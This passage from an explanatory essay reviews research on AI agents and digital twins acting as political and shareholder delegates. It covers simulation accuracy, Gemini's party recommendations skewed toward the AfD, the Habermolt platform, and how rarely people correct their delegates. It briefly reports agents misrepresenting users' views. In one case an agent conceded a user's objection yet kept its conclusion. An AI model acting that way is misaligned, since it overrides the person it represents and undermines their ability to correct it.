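The extra information made the twins more individual. When Claude had both sources, its answers matched the actual person's 73% of the time and those of a generic simulation that knew nothing about the person 64% of the time. With demographic details alone, its answers were closer to the generic simulation's. Much shorter interviews might do nearly as well, since accuracy was 67.1% after the researchers removed 80% of each transcript.

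But the improvement didn't extend to the games, in which people decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger or contribute to a common fund. There, Claude did no better with the interview and survey than with demographic details, and no better than guessing the average choice for everyone. It chose the option that would earn the most money more often than people did. This is worrying for a delegate who has to settle shared costs, because what people say about themselves may not reveal how they act when money is at stake.

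The simulated group's opinions also varied less than the real group's and correlated more strongly with ideology, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.26 among the participants. An assembly of these twins would therefore divide along party lines more often than the people it replaced. Park and colleagues warn that accuracy about individuals doesn't guarantee an accurate picture of a population. Several of them have a financial interest in companies that simulate people, though they designed the study and collected the data before those companies existed.

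A harder test gave much weaker results. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a public collection of more than 500 answers from each of over 2,000 people. Twins built from it were about 72% accurate on questions held back from the same surveys, which is 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) then compared twins with the same people in 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. The twins were 74.8% accurate. The same language model scored 73.4% with no information about the person and 74.6% with only demographic details. Random answers scored 62.9%, because the measure gives partial credit for near misses.

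The personal data was slightly more useful than its almost negligible effect on accuracy suggests. Peng and colleagues also measured how well the twins predicted who would give higher or lower answers than other people. The average correlation was 0.20 with the full data, 0.15 with demographic details and 0.08 with no personal information. The five hundred answers helped, but the correlation was still weak.

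Park's twins may have done better partly because they used a newer model and partly because they faced more familiar questions. Someone's other political opinions are a good guide to their view on abortion or taxes. They are probably a weaker guide to their view on a new question, and group decisions often raise new questions. Amara's delegate at the budget meeting had to know how she would react to a failing roof, a task closer to what Peng and colleagues tested.

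Digital twins have also worked poorly for pollsters, who need only accurate totals. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reports for the Pew Research Center that surveys of digital twins estimate public opinion poorly and are especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. Claude had estimated Black voters' support for presidential candidates almost exactly, so a model that accurately estimates a group's vote may still be wrong about its other opinions. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that the simulated respondents exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) concludes more generally that accurately predicting answers doesn't establish how many real people a survey can do without.

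### Asking a model how to vote

A less ambitious use of AI is to advise people who still cast their own votes. Voting advice websites, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, already compare people's opinions with party programmes and suggest the closest party. A chatbot can do the same in conversation, though few people seem to want this yet. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8% of US adults used chatbots to learn about that year's elections.

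Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, published in November 2026, tested how good the advice would be. They took 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election and gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash their positions on taxes and spending, immigration and climate policy, along with how much they cared about each. Gemini then recommended a party. Atkinson and Saproza scored the match between a voter and a party as

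−(w₁|x₁ − z₁| + w₂|x₂ − z₂| + w₃|x₃ − z₃|)

Here x is the voter's position on an issue, from 1 to 11, z is the party's position according to a survey of experts, and w is the issue's importance to the voter, from 1 to 5. If a voter is at 9 on immigration, rates its importance as 5 and picks a party at 7, that issue lowers the score by 10.

Gemini's choice would have been a better match than the party they had voted for for just over half of the voters. For about a third the two were the same, and for about 12% Gemini's choice was worse. The average gain was about 32% higher for the least educated people than for the most educated, and 43% higher for those least interested in politics than for those most interested. Existing advice websites mostly attract educated people who follow politics, so chatbots might reach those who would benefit more.

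Gemini recommended the same best match as the expert method 68% of the time, but its errors favored some parties over others. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, compared with 19% under the expert method and 15% who had actually voted for the party. It recommended the left-wing Die Linke to less than 2%, compared with 5% under the expert method. If everyone had followed Gemini's recommendations, most people would have had at least as good a match as before, but the vote totals would have shifted sharply. Die Linke could have lost its place in parliament, since German parties normally need 5% of the vote to win seats.

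Atkinson and Saproza could not identify the cause. Gemini's training data may have included more about the AfD than about smaller parties, or Gemini may place the parties differently from the experts, who could be wrong in some cases. The study also covers only three issues, and people have other reasons for choosing a party. But a voting website can publish its formula for critics to examine, whereas nobody can fully trace how Gemini produced a recommendation.

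### What accurate prediction leaves out

Even a twin that made no mistakes might be a poor substitute for its principal. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) discuss both the Brazilian project and the consensus-writing experiment of Jarrett and colleagues. They set aside doubts about accuracy, granting that AI agents could surely represent people's preferences more faithfully than politicians do. Their objections concern other things people need from democracy.

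A majority vote gives the losers a reason to accept defeat, because anyone can understand the procedure and see that they lost. When a language model turns people's opinions into a decision, nobody can inspect or reproduce the steps, or be sure that the model was free of bias and tampering. Lazar and Manuali doubt that the losers could reasonably be expected to accept such a decision, however well the model had predicted everyone's views.

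This objection is strong against a model that makes the decision, but weaker against twins that only fill in ballots, because the group can count those ballots by ordinary majority rule and anyone can check the count. The losers still can't check whether the ballots match the people, and after Claude's errors about men and women, they would have good reason to ask. The best answer is to have each person approve their ballot before the count. Gudiño-Rosero describes something similar, a collection of agents "each controlled by its own human" instead of one AI politician. The losers would then face votes that their neighbours had endorsed, and each twin would have the authority that a correct prediction can't supply. But approving ballots takes time, and it offers little protection if people approve whatever they see.

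Lazar and Manuali's other main objection is that a simulated debate omits much of what a human debate contributes. A twin extrapolates from what its principal thought at the time of the interview, though Lazar and Manuali accept that going back to the person several times could fix this. But people also change their minds by meeting those who disagree with them, which Lazar and Manuali value in itself as well as for the decision it produces. Political argument brings out information that would otherwise stay hidden, and some participants come up with new proposals. Lazar and Manuali also doubt that agents would be as varied in their thinking as the people they represent. Without that variety, the jury theorem gives little reason to trust the agents' collective decision.

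The evidence so far supports the view that agents express less varied opinions than the people they represent. Shao's agents agreed far more often than the people they replaced, and agents on the Habermolt platform also produced similar opinions.

The most persuasive reply is that hardly anyone would debate 67 policy proposals with their fellow citizens anyway. Lazar and Manuali themselves note that voters are unwilling to spend much time on deliberation. For many questions, the realistic alternative to a twin is voting for a party's whole bundle of policies, or not voting at all. Twins could handle those questions and leave people more time for the few they care about. People could still take part wherever they chose, which partly answers the further complaint that nobody develops civic virtue by delegating politics to an AI agent.

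Elected representatives debate, can persuade one another, and answer for their decisions afterwards. AI twins that only voted would lose these benefits. Lazar and Manuali allow that agents might recover some of them if someone built a "virtual political sphere" for them to interact in. A twin could also present good arguments to the person it represents before the vote, as a careful trustee would.

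That arrangement makes most sense for large electorates, whose members could never all meet. The five owners could discuss the roof in an evening. Bruno might persuade Amara to pay for a better repair, or she might suggest a cheaper one that nobody else had considered. Either would be hard to predict from an interview done last year.

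## Do people notice and correct a delegate that serves them badly?

An AI agent trained on last year's interview could still serve its principal well if the principal checked its work and corrected it. People can correct an agent, or take back a vote from a human delegate, only if they look at what the delegate did, recognise that it was wrong and make the effort to act.

### An assembly of AI agents

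On Habermolt, a public platform that Low and colleagues described in May 2026, AI agents discuss political, social and ethical questions on behalf of their users. The platform gives people unusually full control over their agents. At the time of writing, it had 159 agents, 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions.

An agent interviews its user in a chat and keeps notes in a *memory*, a text document that it uses in every discussion. The user sets how often the agent looks for new discussions. If it judges its memory sufficient for a discussion, it joins and writes a short opinion without consulting the user. It is instructed to state a clear position without hedging, or to admit that it has none if the memory gives no clear signal. Users can also send the agent to a particular discussion, and it then interviews them about the topic first.

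Agents can propose statements for the whole group to adopt, and each agent ranks all the proposals by how well they fit its user's values. The platform chooses among them with the Schulze method, which compares proposals in pairs and can pick a winner even when majority preferences form a cycle. If an agent adds a proposal later, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the other agents reconsider.

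Users can edit the memory, opinions, rankings and proposals at any time, and the platform recalculates the winner at once. They can rewrite an opinion themselves, tell the agent what is wrong with it, or withdraw it. A weekly email shows each user the recent action by their agent that another language model rates as most likely to misrepresent them.

Users had some reason to check their agents. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a discussion were, using a score that rises as texts get closer in meaning. Opinions written without consulting the user averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that people ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747, so one model's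 tendencies probably don't explain the similarity.

Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who agree to an interview may hold more distinctive views. Similar opinions can also be accurate, if the users agree. But agents with longer memories, and so more information about their users, wrote opinions that were slightly more like everyone else's (a correlation of 0.15). Low and colleagues note that users whose agents have long memories may be a narrower group.

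The winning statements were also vague. Low and colleagues compared the platform's method with nine others in ten discussions, using two language models as judges. Both judges rated the platform's statements the most representative, but gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. A user who reads a vague statement will find little to object to, even if the agent has misunderstood the user's views.

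### Eight users out of 91

Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion on the platform, only 8 had ever revised one. The share of opinions revised was higher, at 18%, perhaps because agents can also update their own opinions.

Low revision could mean that users were satisfied or that they weren't looking. Let m be the share of users whose agent misrepresented them, s the share of those who saw the mistake, and c the share of those who then corrected it. If people revise opinions only to correct mistakes, then

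m × s × c = 8/91, or about 9%.

The same revision rate is consistent with very different levels of misrepresentation. If users noticed and corrected every mistake, the agents misrepresented 9% of them. If only one in eight misrepresented users noticed the mistake, and four in five of those corrected it, the agents misrepresented 88%.

To tell them apart, the platform could estimate how often agents make mistakes by showing a random sample of opinions to the users concerned, including those who never log in, and asking whether each opinion was right. A record of which opinions users had opened would help show how many mistakes they saw. With users' consent, the platform could also plant a few false opinions and count how many of them users caught. The platform can't currently tell whether people revise an opinion because the agent got it wrong or because they have changed their mind, so Low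 and colleagues suggest asking them.

The few complaints on record show what kinds of mistakes occur, but not how often. Users objected that opinions were too strong, left out part of their view or were hard to read. One user had the agent describe AI as "supporting" infrastructure instead of "essential". Of 12 exchanges in which users explained what was wrong, 9 ended with a saved revision. In one of the other three, the user challenged the agent's conclusion in favour of world government by objecting that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent conceded this but kept its conclusion, and the user gave up. About half of the complaints followed a one-off email asking people to review opinions that were likely to be wrong, so the total may overstate how often people complain unprompted.

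Correcting an agent's memory affects only what the agent writes afterwards. If a mistaken note has already led to 50 opinions in 50 discussions, the user must find and revise each one. Low and colleagues point out that this burden grows with the agent's activity, so it is heaviest for the people who delegate most.

### Expecting the AI to choose as you would

People have little reason to check an agent if they assume it would choose as they would. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested this assumption with 300 people in the United States. Participants first made nine decisions with small amounts of money at stake. They then read the instructions for an AI chatbot acting for a busy user and predicted its average choice in the same situations. A prediction within 10% of the right answer earned a bonus. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which was current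 at the time of the experiment in January 2025.

| Decision | People's average choice | Their average prediction for the AI | The AI's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, when the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

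In all nine decisions, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. He and colleagues measured this by

r = 1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|)

where X is people's average choice, P their average prediction and Y the AI's average choice. A score of 1 means that people predicted the AI perfectly, and 0 means that they expected it to choose exactly as people do. The scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20.

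Participants also expected the AI to resemble them personally. For every 10 extra tokens someone gave the stranger, they predicted the AI would give about 3.5 more. Generous people also predicted more generosity in a situation they had not faced themselves, so they weren't just repeating remembered answers. Experience with AI made little difference. When He and colleagues asked another 300 people to predict other participants' choices, these people projected their own tastes to a similar degree, but their average predictions were far more accurate.

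He and colleagues also modelled how these errors affect delegation. Suppose the AI's choice differs by b from the average person's ideal, upwards as often as downwards, and a particular user's ideal differs from that average by θ. If the loss is the squared distance from the user's ideal, delegating costs b² + θ² on average. But the user expects it to cost only

r²b² + (1 − ρ)²θ²

where ρ measures how far the user projects personal tastes onto the AI. With r = 0.15 and ρ = 0.4, which are close to typical values in the experiment, a user for whom b and θ are both 10 expects a loss of about 38 and suffers one of 200. Such users delegate too often.

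A better AI can leave users worse off. Suppose a user with average tastes and an r of 0.5 would lose 100 by guessing and more by studying the question. If b is 21, the user expects to lose 110 by delegating, so they guess. If an improved AI lowers b to 19, the expected loss falls to 90, so the user delegates and actually loses 361.

The participants predicted choices but didn't delegate any, and the AI knew nothing about them. Expecting an agent to resemble you is more reasonable if it has interviewed you. Seeing an agent's results might also correct false expectations, although participants in Anthropic's Project Deal saw their agents' results and still showed little sign of noticing when they had the weaker agent.

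### Recall in the Pirate Party

Human delegates have been subject to instant recall for longer. Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015), in *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, analysed the German Pirate Party's use of LiquidFeedback from August 2010 to November 2013. The records covered 13,836 users, almost 500,000 votes and 14,964 delegations. Members could delegate everything, one subject area or a single issue. Votes were public, so anyone could check how a delegate had voted.

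Most voters carried nobody else's vote, while a few "super-voters" carried many. Only 38 people ever held more than 100 delegations, and delegations became more unequally distributed over time. Members did not choose delegates mainly for shared opinions. Before one member delegated to another, the two had voted the same way 61% of the time, compared with 51% for a random pair.

This concentration changed fewer results than critics feared. Kling and colleagues found that about 85% of outcomes would have been the same without delegated votes. Powerful delegates reversed only about a third of the results they could have reversed. Kling and colleagues attribute this to members' careful choice of delegates, public voting and the threat of immediate recall.

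The threat of recall is a plausible explanation, but they didn't test it. They charted how many delegations members removed over time, but didn't examine whether delegates lost more delegations after voting against their principals' views. Super-voters may also have sided with the majority because most proposals were popular. The typical member approved about 71% of them.

One pattern suggests that delegates did not follow their principals closely. As members gained experience, the share of proposals they approved when voting for themselves fell from about 80% to below 50%. When Kling and colleagues included the votes that delegates cast for them, the share settled at about 70%. Members may have voted for themselves mainly to oppose proposals, which would explain part of the difference. But recall should remove delegates who approve proposals that their principals would now reject.

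Some members responded to the super-voters by leaving. After a party congress in 2011, members debated whether the system was democratic, and many became inactive. A member who stops logging in may leave a delegation in place, so the delegate can keep voting on behalf of someone who no longer follows the party's decisions. LiquidFeedback's developers later added an option to remove inactive users automatically.

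### Large holders and small ones

More recent evidence about human delegates comes from blockchain organisations, whose members vote in proportion to the digital tokens they hold and can usually delegate those votes. Messias and Ide (2025) examined several of these organisations in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, using data up to June 2025. In ENS, which manages names for blockchain accounts, a single delegate held more than half of the delegated voting power. It took 13 delegates to reach half in Compound, a lending service, and 16 in Uniswap, a currency exchange.

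Results elsewhere were similar but uneven. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) reports that delegated voting power is generally more concentrated than direct voting power, although the difference was negligible in about 40% of the organisations with delegation. The one exception was 0x Protocol, which lets an account divide its votes among several delegates. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) found that Uniswap's largest voter cast 46% of the votes on average, though concentration was gradually declining.

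Few people seem to change delegates. By June 2025, ENS had recorded about 120,000 choices of delegate, including later changes. Messias and Ide counted about 114,000 links between accounts and delegates, including accounts that chose themselves, so most accounts probably chose once and never switched. As on Habermolt, people may be content with their delegates or may not be paying attention.

People also get little help choosing a good delegate. Many pick one on the website Tally, which lists candidates by voting power, by number of supporters or at random. Messias and Ide argue that the rankings help popular delegates become more popular, whether or not those delegates share their supporters' priorities.

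The power to withdraw votes also gives some principals much more influence over a delegate than others. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) found that in Compound and Uniswap, delegates who relied on no single holder for more than half of their tokens held about 10% of the votes or less. Suppose a delegate holds a million votes, of which 600,000 come from an investment fund and 100 each from 4,000 individuals. The fund can remove 60% of the delegate's votes at once. An individual who leaves removes 0.01%, and all 4,000 leaving together would remove 40%. Recall may therefore keep this delegate answerable to the fund while doing very little for the individuals.

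### Voting by fund managers

People who own shares through an index fund usually have a delegate they never think about, the fund's manager, who votes at company meetings for everyone invested in the fund. Some managers now let investors choose a voting policy instead. In 2025, investors at Vanguard, one of the largest managers, could choose to follow each company's board, put wealth first, emphasise environmental and social goals, mirror other shareholders' votes, or keep Vanguard's own policy.

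Vanguard (2025) reports that about 82,000 of roughly 4 million eligible investors, or 2%, had made a choice. They held $9 billion of the $264 billion total, a little over 3%. Vanguard's more prominent figure of 9% counts only money held directly in Vanguard accounts.

Satisfaction is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In a Vanguard survey, 57% of investors said they were interested in such programmes, though saying so takes less effort than joining one. Investors who did choose a policy put only 35% of their money behind Vanguard's own. People who disagree with that policy have the most reason to join, so the other investors may be happier with it. But among Vanguard's direct customers, those under 45 put 42% of their participating money behind the environmental and social policy, compared with 17% for older customers, so no single policy is likely to suit everyone.

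The number of people eligible for the programmes has grown quickly since then. Vanguard (2026) reported about 22 million eligible investors in February and a significant rise in participation, but gave no new count of participants. At BlackRock, clients had committed $923 billion of the $3.96 trillion eligible by 30 June 2026, or about 23%. This is a share of money rather than people, and the eligible assets include those of institutions, which have the resources to study voting policies. BlackRock says that the vast majority of its clients leave the voting to the company.

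A small investor may be sensible to ignore how a fund manager votes, since one person's shares hardly ever decide the result. Checking the votes would also be a huge task. Vanguard's voting policies covered nearly 14,000 ballot items at 1,300 company meetings in the 2025 season. So an investor can be right to ignore the votes even if the manager is casting many of them against the investor's wishes.

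### AI representatives for shareholders

Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose giving each investor an AI agent to do this work. The agent would learn the investor's views from questionnaires, open-ended answers and perhaps a long interview, and then estimate the probability that the investor would support each proposal. If investor i owns a share vᵢ of the fund and would support the proposal with probability pᵢ, the fund's estimated support is

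v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + … + vₙpₙ

The fund could divide its votes in that proportion or cast them all with the majority. It could also round each probability to a Yes or a No first, which can change the result. Suppose three investors own 50%, 30% and 20% of a fund, and their probabilities of support are 60%, 10% and 60%. Estimated support is 45% without rounding and 70% with it. An investor who checked only whether the agent had predicted Yes or No would miss the decision about rounding, which mattered as much as the prediction.

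In the proposal, each agent would tell its investor how it had voted and why. The investor could correct misunderstandings or add information, and the agent would use what it learned in later votes. Fulay and colleagues hope the explanations would draw people into company decisions, especially when an agent voted in an unexpected way. They also warn that people might stop paying attention, so they recommend pilot programmes that track whether trust leads to engagement or passive delegation.

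The best argument for the proposal is that small investors have so little influence now. Even an imperfect agent might represent someone better than a fund manager who knows nothing about their views. But the safeguard resembles the one on Habermolt, where users could read and correct everything and few did. Those users had also sought out a site for political discussion, whereas most investors in an index fund probably chose it to avoid thinking about individual companies.

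A fund could test its agents without relying on every investor to pay attention. Each season it could ask 400 randomly chosen investors to review one vote cast in their name. If nearly all of them replied, the fund could estimate the agents' overall error rate to within about five percentage points. It might learn, for example, that the agents sided with company boards too often. An investor whose agent had misunderstood them would probably not be among the 400, and would still have to notice the mistake without help.
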